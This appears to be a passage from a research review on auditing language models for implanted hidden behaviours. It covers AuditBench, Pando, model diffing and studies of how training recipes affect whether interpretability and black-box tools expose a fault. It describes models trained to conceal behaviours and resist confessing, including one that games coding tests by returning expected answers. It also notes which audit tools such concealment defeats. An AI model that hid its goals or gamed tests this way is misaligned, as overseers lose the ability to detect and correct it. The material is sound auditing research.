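Team 4, which had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, identified less than 15 percent of the preferences. Team 3 had the weights but never used them. By prefilling answers, it got the model to mention reward models and an Oxford study that exists only in the invented documents, and it planned to search the training data for those terms. It found the documents slightly sooner by searching for a fictional person's name. The difference between Teams 3 and 4 therefore suggests the value of training data rather than of access to internals. Team 4's failure mainly shows that the secrecy training made the task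 hard. The task was still possible by conversation alone, because the model would describe the Oxford study to anyone who knew to ask about it.

Team 1's time also deserves less weight, since the team was fastest partly because the organisers formed it around someone who had already finished. They had planned a single team with SAEs, but one member found the documents within 90 minutes on the first morning, so they split the team in two to let the others keep working.

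Marks and colleagues later found an easier way to get the same result. The successful investigator had given the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through almost 200 active latents before one led to the documents. A semantic search, which ranks texts by how close their meaning is to a query, placed one of the invented documents 20th out of 4.5 million for the same sentence. The search uses a small separate model, so it cannot reveal what the model under investigation has learned. The SAE may also have been only matching topics.

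In other tests, the SAE led to the documents where semantic search failed, starting from a recipe with misplaced chocolate or even just the marker that opens the assistant's turn. But the people who ran these tests already knew the answer. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can help audits in principle, and that more blind trials are needed to know whether it does in practice.

### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

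Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a test once they know the hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with an AI agent and provides 56 trained models for it to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

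The researchers trained in each behaviour in two ways. One used 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other used 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. In a summary of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents confessed about half the time on test prompts designed to extract confessions. The researchers therefore added one of two kinds of training against confession, which gives 56 models (14 behaviours × 2 × 2).

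The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and 12 of the 13 configurations also give it one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it narrows its findings to at most ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the true behaviour. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, which made 896 runs per configuration.

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
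|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the above three, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 inputs at once and the investigator receives all the outputs. Petri, an automated auditor, had already held hundreds of conversations with each model.

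The five white-box tools were the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On average, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent for models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training, and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points for models given the stricter secrecy training. These effects nearly cancel, so across all 56 models the white-box tools did about as well as plain chat. Steering towards honesty accounts for much of this poor average. Judging from the figures, the other four tools together were about 3 points better than plain chat, still far below the scaffolded black-box tools.

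White-box tools did help with some behaviours. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when specific laws come up. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles, but it reached 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. No white-box tool helped the investigator expose the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the investigator exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder secrecy training. When these models had to write the user's messages, they invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test.

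Commenters on the post announcing *AuditBench* disagreed about how much this result counts against interpretability. One had expected white-box tools to have an advantage, because the secrecy training targeted only black-box attacks, and saw the result as bad news for using white-box tools in audits. Another replied that it counts mainly against current tools, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible with access to a model's internals. The second reading fits the evidence better, because five tools are a small sample of a large class.

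Results from newer methods are still inconclusive. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains models to report behaviours they have learned, and reports a 59 percent success rate on these models. The next-best tool in that comparison scored 53 percent, so the 59 percent is not directly comparable with the 58.0 percent in the table. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares each model with a reference model in two ways. The white-box method keeps only the strongest direction in the differences between the weights of the trained model and its original, while the black-box method exaggerates the differences in predicted words. The two methods performed about equally well.

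### Why good evidence often did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. A language model that knew the hidden behaviour read each tool's output and judged whether that output would point an auditor towards the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this discrepancy the tool-to-agent gap.

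The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding solves both problems by automatically producing many varied inputs, which explains why the same tools worked much better with it.

Other tools distracted the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When given Petri's transcripts, it asked about a third as many questions of its own, and it identified the models that secretly prioritise animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 when it used plain chat.

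Relevant evidence did not always lead the investigator to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE listed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Hindsight may partly explain why the evidence seemed relevant, because the judge knew the answer, and a latent for contest formats suggests cheating on tests only to someone who already suspects it. The researchers also ran a stricter test, in which a model had to produce ten guesses from the tool's output alone.

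Auditing is easier when the auditor suspects a specific behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small part of a model's weights on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and measure how readily the model learns it. They made five models that misbehave only when the prompt indicates that nobody reviews the answers, and gave each a twin without the hidden behaviour. Training 5 percent of the weights distinguished the models from their twins, whereas ten prefilling and role-playing attacks did not. The models with the hidden behaviour learned to show it in all contexts faster than their twins did. The twins make this a well-controlled test, but the auditor must guess the behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

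### The dispute over budgets

One objection to AuditBench is that some of its tools could test far more inputs than others. The scaffolded tools run up to 100 new inputs per call, and the investigator can call them repeatedly and suggest what to explore. Petri held about 318 conversations with each model, and the investigator received the 50 most suspicious. The logit lens, SAE and oracle tools return a fixed analysis of 50 generic prompts. The investigator cannot use the SAE tool to check, for example, which latents are active when a user mentions working at Anthropic. If a behaviour appears only in that situation, the analysis may contain no trace of it, and the tool's failure is then weak evidence about SAEs.

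One defence of the comparison is that real auditors will use each tool in whatever way works best, and running a model on many inputs is easy. The budget also doesn't explain all the results. Petri had a large budget but did worse than plain chat. The steering tools work on any prompt the investigator writes, yet steering towards honesty lowered the success rate by 13 points.

AuditBench used SAEs made for the original Llama, which may also not have suited the models being tested. The teams in the hidden-objective audit could train their own SAEs on the data they were investigating, including the invented documents, so they had a much better chance of getting a latent for the hidden objective.

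*Pando*, the benchmark whose ground truth is a decision tree, instead gives every method the same ten inputs. This makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the tool, but it also removes a black-box investigator's main advantage, the freedom to choose the next input.

### Honest, absent and false explanations

Pando's models answer yes or no to questions such as whether to buy a car, given ten fields such as its colour and horsepower. The researchers drew a random decision tree for each model and trained Gemma-2-2B to follow it, keeping only models with over 95 percent accuracy. A tree of depth d uses d of the ten fields. There are 720 models in total, 20 for each combination of three scenarios, four depths and three kinds of explanation.

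The explanations are the main innovation. Some models learned to follow their answer with the true reason, for example that the level of oversight is low. Others learned to give only the answer, and a third group learned to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the real one.

For each model, GPT-5.1 receives ten random inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on those inputs, and writes a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other inputs, and the score is the share of the model's answers it predicts correctly. One black-box baseline uses only the ten examples, and the other also includes the model's own explanations, which the researchers obtain by prefilling "yes, because" or "no, because".

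| Added to the ten examples | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

RelP is a gradient attribution method that passes relevance scores back through the network instead of ordinary gradients. Each figure is uncertain by about 2 points.

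Both gradient methods beat the ten examples alone in every column. They beat the model's own explanation only when the model does not explain itself honestly, and plain gradients do only slightly better when it gives no explanation at all. When the model explains itself honestly, asking it works better than any white-box tool. An experimenter who tested RelP only on honest models, and did not ask them for their reasons, would have reported a 6.4-point gain from looking inside the network.

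*Pando* expresses this problem as an inequality. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

The term I is the information that W provides about Y to someone who already has D, V and X. If I is 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the tool can add at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the examples and the explanation already determine the answer, the tool can add nothing.

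The inequality applies to a perfect predictor, which GPT-5.1 is not. The researchers also ran a simple program that searches for decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote. The program uses no language model and has no access to the network, but it assumes that the rule is a tree. It scored 76.3, 77.1 and 78.5 in the three columns, about the same as plain gradients and, for models with false explanations, RelP. A gain of a few points over GPT-5.1 therefore doesn't prove that a tool found information that wasn't in the examples.

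A second score, an F1 that compares the fields in the predicted rule with those in the real tree, gives better evidence that gradients help. For models without explanations, RelP scored 78.4 percent, compared with 68.0 for the tree search and 61.6 for the examples alone. At depth four, RelP's advantage over the examples alone was 22.7 points on this score but only 3.6 on accuracy. A tree of that depth has 16 endpoints, so ten examples leave at least six unseen. Gradients can reveal which fields matter, but the investigator still has to work out the thresholds and the answers.

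### The topic or the decision

To see why most of the tools failed, the researchers converted each tool's output into a score for every field and examined what explained the variation in the scores. If a tool gives colour a score of 8 and brand a score of 2 whichever one the model uses, the identity of the field explains all the variation, and the scores contain no information about the rule. If the tool instead gives 8 to whichever field is in the rule and 2 to the other, whether a field is in the rule explains all the variation.

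The analysis covered 80 models from the car scenario and the five fields that have only two values. The table shows the share of variance each factor explains. The last two columns show what each adds to the columns before it.

| Tool | Which field it is | The field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Plain gradients | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
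| SAE, raw activity | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| SAE, reweighted | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| SAE, chosen by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

RelP's scores mostly depend on whether the model uses the field. The logit lens's output mostly depends on which field the model is reading about, so it would be similar for two models with different rules. The researchers conclude that such tools reflect how the network represents the task rather than how it decides. That conclusion fits the logit lens and the reweighted SAE well. For the other two SAE versions, none of the three factors explains much, so their scores look more like noise than a record of the topic.

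Converting the output of the SAEs and the logit lens into scores may also have lost some information. The SAE scores count only latents whose descriptions mention the field, and the logit lens score is the strength of the field's name among the predicted words, so both could miss information about the decision that is present in another form. But GPT-5.1 received the tools' actual output and did no better with it.

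The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code, search for better methods by trying 78 variants over about 25 hours. The best one improved on RelP's accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, mostly within the margin of error, and the agent found no new source of information about the rule.

Pando suits gradient attribution unusually well because the relevant facts are labelled fields at known places in the input, and the output is a single yes or no. With AuditBench's models, an investigator would first have to guess which output to explain, and a model's tendency to favour Russia may not depend on any particular word.

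### What a correct answer establishes

AuditBench counts a run as successful if one of ten guesses matches a short description. A reader of the announcement pointed out that this is a low bar. A successful investigator who lists ten guesses also makes about nine wrong ones, which someone would have to check. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are also common in chat models, so an investigator might list them without any evidence. A useful control would be to run the investigator on an unmodified Llama and count how often its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours.

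Judging an answer against a one-sentence description of the behaviour also doesn't test which of many possible mechanisms produces that behaviour. A model trained on conversations may have learned the behaviour as a habit, while one trained on documents may retrieve facts about the character it plays and act on them. AuditBench includes both kinds of model for every behaviour and uses the same answer key for both.

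The sentence describing the trained behaviour can also leave out part of what the training did. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from the first version of their models and found that some models wrote the user's reply after their own answer. They traced this to an error in the data for the stricter secrecy training, then retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An investigator who reported this fault would have received no credit, even though the report was correct.

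Marks and colleagues required more. A team had to name the common cause and at least 47 of the 52 preferences, which nobody could do by luck. But a team that had found the documents could easily obtain the list, so the grade depended mostly on finding them.

Predicting unseen cases is a stricter test of a rule. In Pando, a vague statement such as "the model cares about oversight" gets no credit unless GPT-4.1 can use it to predict a yes or no for each new input, and a wrong threshold lowers the score. Accuracy still needs a baseline, because copying the model's answer to the most similar of the ten examples is right about 65 percent of the time without any rule.

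Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead ask for predictions of whether a given edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. A claim that an edit would change the behaviour counts as true if the edit changes its frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change is 15 points or less. This penalizes an investigator who has only noticed that some phrase tends to accompany the behaviour. It also restricts which tools researchers can test, because a tool that intervenes on the model could run the experiment instead of predicting its result. Karvonen and colleagues state that they use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour, not about the model's internal computation.

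The same limit applies to Pando, because networks can follow the same tree in different ways. Identifying which three of ten fields a model uses gives log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits of information, all of it about the input. RelP uses the network's internals to compute its scores, but the investigator receives a ranking of input fields.

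## Whether implanted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones

A tool's score on model organisms is useful only if it predicts how well the tool will work on models with natural faults. The prediction fails if implanting a fault leaves traces that ordinary training does not, because the tool can then succeed on model organisms just by detecting those traces.

### Traces in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found traces of finetuning in model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Of the 33 models they tested, 20 had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

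The method requires a copy of the model from before this training. The researchers ran both versions on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations in the middle layer from the trained model's, and averaged the differences:

δ_j = average over passages of (h_j^trained − h_j^original)

Averaging removes most of what depends on the passage and keeps the changes that training made across all passages. To interpret δ_j, the researchers inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and recorded which words came out. They also used it to steer the trained model. For the cat model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered, the model began a joke about a barista with a cozy cat coffee.

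An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad subject of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. An agent that had 50 prompts but not the results did so for 39 percent. The first agent identified specific details of the training for 30 percent of the organisms, and the second for 1 percent.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training loss by favouring cake-related text whatever the input. They tested this by restoring the original model's activations only along the direction of δ_j. Predictions on the training documents got worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them. In the third, a Gemma model, predictions on ordinary text got slightly worse, but this also happened when the researchers restored control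 directions.

Adding just 4,000 ordinary passages to 40,000 training documents greatly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. In one Llama model, the smaller addition reduced the traces to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Mixing in ordinary text may therefore weaken the traces partly by weakening the implanted behaviour itself.

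Broad chat training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, left few or no traces. Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces are specific to narrow training. That seems right for this method, but chat training has no single subject for the method to identify. This result therefore doesn't show that every tool would miss a particular bad habit learned during chat training.

### Seven recipes for the same behaviour

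*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) varied the training while holding the behaviour fixed. Its 61 models are versions of OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1b with one of three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military.

They used three kinds of training. Two are from AuditBench, one using conversations that show the behaviour and the other using documents that describe it. The third is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model sees pairs of answers and learns to make the preferred one more likely. They used each kind with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six recipes, all of which add the behaviour to a finished model. The seventh, integrated DPO, instead repeats the preference stage of OLMo's original training, with the behaviour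 in less than 2.5 percent of about 378,000 pairs. This is possible because OLMo's developers published their data. Of the seven recipes, integrated DPO is the closest to how a model might pick up a habit by accident.

A behaviour that appears more often may be easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate until the rates roughly matched. On relevant prompts, the OLMo models showed the cake behaviour about 30 percent of the time, the food behaviour about 12 percent and the submarine behaviour about 77 percent. Without the training, OLMo mentions submarines in 21 percent of its answers to the military prompts. An investigator who saw only ordinary outputs learned almost nothing about most of the models, except those trained on submarine documents, which the researchers therefore left out.

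They tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects for changes in how successive layers encode information. In the main tests, they applied each tool to the difference between a model and its ancestor. The table shows the share of probability that the logit lens assigned to words related to the behaviour, using the best of three layers for each OLMo model.

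| Recipe | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed data | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Conversations | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed data | 2.1% | 0.12% | excluded |
| Documents | 2.4% | 0.04% | excluded |

For submarines, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the behaviour is about equally common in all five models. The order of the recipes also changes from column to column. For example, training on documents gives the most readable cake model but the least readable food model. Many of the small values may be noise. Szablewski and colleagues estimated the noise by scoring each model for the behaviours it did not have.

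Chance in training doesn't explain the spread, because most scores barely moved when the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in two other orders. But replacing the submarine data with wholly synthetic examples of the same behaviour made the models harder to interpret. Switching from OLMo to Gemma also sometimes changed how the recipes ranked.

The integrated models had essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every behaviour when tested with activation oracles and steering. The logit lens gave a similar result for submarines but not for Italian food.

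Distillation also made behaviours harder to find. The researchers trained 96 students, each on answers written by a teacher that showed one of the behaviours. Students of OLMo teachers started as clean Gemma models, and students of Gemma teachers started as clean OLMo models. An investigator using activation oracles identified the behaviour 16.3 percent of the time in students of trained teachers, compared with 41.1 percent in directly trained models. The rate was 5.6 percent for students of DPO teachers and 28.9 percent for students whose teachers had learned from conversations.

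Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training data are stylistically odd, and that a student avoids this oddity by learning from a model's normal prose. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because all the students learned from written answers and still differed greatly. The differences presumably come from something in those answers that depends on how the teacher was made, but nobody has identified it. Students were not especially hard to read when their teachers had only been instructed to show the behaviour. Those teachers often showed it in the wrong contexts, which may have made it easier to detect.

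### Why mixing data had different effects

Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect in the new models. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered the score substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and left it about the same in four. Minder and colleagues had found a reliable drop with far less unrelated data.

The two experiments held different things constant. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 documents and added other text, so the behaviour could weaken. Szablewski and colleagues kept the behaviour's frequency the same, which sometimes required training on more examples of it. Their cake model trained with mixed DPO data had about 6,750 examples of the behaviour, compared with 2,688 for the unmixed one. The extra examples may have restored the trace that the mixing removed.

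The amount of training may also explain why tools did worse here than in earlier work. The document-only OLMo models were trained on 960 examples about cakes or 224 about Italian food. Minder and colleagues report that training on fewer documents also weakens the traces.

### Checking more than the behaviour

A model organism can show the right behaviour and still be a poor stand-in for a real model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three groups of checks, each of which compares the organism with the model it came from:

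- **Behaviour.** The organism should show the behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- **Capability.** It should keep its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality.
- **Naturalness.** A judge should be unable to tell its worked solutions to maths problems from the original's, and activation differences on unrelated text should not reveal what it was trained to do.

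The researchers applied the checks to 80 of the Pando models that follow a decision tree about car purchases and give no explanations. These models had kept 86 percent of the original model's chat score, and the judge recognised their solutions 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then retrained all 80 with DPO on the same trees, to at least 95 percent accuracy. The chat score rose to about 94 percent of the original model's, and the judge's accuracy fell to about 55 percent.

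Next, they asked whether the checks predict how well tools recover the trees. In the released models, higher capability went with better recovery for almost every tool. But it also went with better recovery by an investigator that used no tool and saw only ten of the model's answers, and a model's exam score cannot affect what those ten answers reveal. The correlations arose because some trees are so simple that one field nearly determines the answer. Such trees are easier to guess and do less damage when a model learns them. The correlations disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how simple each tree was.

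Comparing each model with its own retrained version avoids the problem because the tree stays the same. Among the nine tools compared this way, the logit lens had the clearest result. It improved most on the models whose exam and chat scores had recovered most. Changes in the four measures of capability and naturalness explained 25 percent of the variance in its improvement beyond what tree depth explained. Circuit tracing showed a weaker link that depended on a few models, and no other tool showed a link that survived correction for multiple tests.

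In one model that makes decisions about cars and depends heavily on brand, retraining moved "BMW" higher in the logit lens's word list for cases where a BMW led to a "no" decision. The investigator's accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.76.

### An apparent conflict

Wang, Bau and Wallace also ran their checks on 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens tended to reveal a model's behaviour better when the model had a higher MMLU score (rank correlation 0.76). More natural models therefore seem easier to interpret, whereas Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often makes models harder to interpret.

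Szablewski and colleagues call a model realistic if the behaviour entered through something like ordinary training, while Wang, Bau and Wallace call it realistic if it still resembles the original model. Distilled students show that a behaviour can be hidden without either kind of realism. They are useful as test cases because they are easy to make and hard to interpret.

The correlation also differs between tools. The figure of 0.76 applies only to the logit lens without a reference model. The table gives the rank correlation with MMLU for each tool Wang, Bau and Wallace tried on these models.

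| Tool | On the difference from the ancestor | On the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | +0.16 | +0.76 |
| Activation oracle | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Only the 0.76 is distinguishable from zero, and its 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.39 to 0.92, because it is based on just 19 models. Most of the results about hidden behaviours come from the kind of test in the left column, so the two studies mostly measured different things.

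The integrated submarine model, for example, is realistic in both senses, because its training resembled the original's and it kept the original's abilities. Szablewski and colleagues found that it had the lowest logit-lens score of the five submarine models when they subtracted the ancestor's activations (3.4 percent), but the highest when they did not (0.08 percent, against 0.02 to 0.05 percent for the others).

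Those second figures are tiny and come from the middle layer, where Szablewski and colleagues reported that every reading taken without a reference model was at or below their noise level. The words that Wang, Bau and Wallace list as relevant include "/sub", "Buccane", "Mines" and "rail", some of which could as easily come from web markup or pirate stories. If DPO makes such words slightly more likely in general, the correlation has nothing to do with submarines. Scoring the cake and food models for submarine words would test this.

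The correlation may also reflect how the models were trained more than how capable they are. Nine of the 19 models learned through DPO. A randomly chosen DPO model scores higher than a randomly chosen other model on MMLU with probability 0.90 and on the logit lens with probability 0.96, after adjusting for the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace acknowledge that the split between DPO and other models accounts for most of the correlation.

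Their own training method offers a way to separate the two. It averages the weights of the trained model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_trained

In one of their medical models, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 barely changed how often the behaviour occurred, while lowering it further restored more of the lost ability but made the behaviour less frequent. Models with slightly different values of q have the same recipe and nearly the same behaviour, but different capabilities. If the logit lens worked better on the more capable models, the recipe could not explain the difference.

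The Pando result is harder to dismiss, because every model there went through the same change of recipe. But Pando applies the lens while the model decides about a car, and a model that retains more ability may represent the decisive field more clearly. *The Model Organism Lottery* applies the lens to general conversations, where a behaviour shows up only if it leaks into other contexts, so retaining more ability may make no difference there.

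Wang, Bau and Wallace trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's race, gender or age bias their answers, for example by choosing lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 of them. For race, the Jacobian lens revealed more in models with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For gender and age, it revealed less in models with better chat quality (−0.40 and −0.49). It remains unexplained why retained ability helps with one bias and hurts with another. The difference between general and relevant text can't account for the change of sign, because the lens was used on all the models with questions where the bias applied.

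The studies also give conflicting advice on mixing unrelated data into the training set. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible without losing the behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend against adding chat data, because in all six comparisons it made the medical models' reasoning easier to tell from the original model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1 percent of the reasoning came as bullet lists, compared with 1.5 percent in the original model. Both recommendations can be right, since mixing can remove signs of the training from the activations but add others to the text the model writes.

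### Behaviour that the testers did not plant

All these organisms carry planted behaviours, so the studies can show that some are harder to interpret but not that the harder ones are more like natural faults. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses models whose behaviour was not planted for the study. Qwen3 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. The test has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that a good answer could mention. An uncensored model supplied the facts and a second model checked them.

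Making the model write the user's next message, which was among the best tools in AuditBench, worked less well here than just asking the question. Sparse autoencoders had helped in the hidden-objective audit, but here most of their latents were tied to the words in the text and added little. By contrast, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports that both black-box and white-box techniques helped auditors with three families of models trained to keep secrets.

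Other tools worked well. Raw text completion, which had come first in AuditBench, and filling the prompt with examples of truthful answers were among the best. Training the smaller Qwen model to be honest about unrelated subjects raised the share of facts it revealed over ten answers from 26 to 73 percent. Probes trained on unrelated statements also detected many of the false answers. On the smaller model they did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answer, but on the larger one they did worse.

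This is the closest of these tests to a natural case, but it doesn't isolate the effect of implanting a behaviour. Alibaba also trained its models to censor deliberately, though as part of much broader training. The testers already knew which topics the models censor and were looking for the missing facts, whereas an auditor in AuditBench has to discover the behaviour. A cleaner comparison would use several recipes to train an uncensored model to censor the same topics at the same rate, then run the same tools on the resulting models and Alibaba's.

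### Ranking tools across recipes

Until someone compares how easily tools find implanted and natural behaviours, a score can only describe how a tool performs with a particular training recipe. For example, AuditBench's white-box tools, which look inside the model, clearly helped with only one of its four training combinations. A benchmark that used only that combination would have shown that such tools help.

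Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models made with different training objectives, data mixtures and base models, including models distilled from DPO-trained teachers. They also recommend reporting how often each model shows its behaviour. AuditBench did not match these frequencies across its groups of models, so differences between the groups may partly reflect how strong the behaviour is. Tools also need separate rankings with and without a reference model, since an auditor often has no earlier version of the model to compare it with.

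The number of recipes limits what such a ranking can establish, however many models there are of each. Suppose two tools are equally good overall, each recipe favours one of them at random, and there are no ties. One of the two will then win on all of n recipes with probability

2 × (1/2)^n

For AuditBench's four combinations of training, that is 1 in 8. For seven recipes it is 1 in 64.
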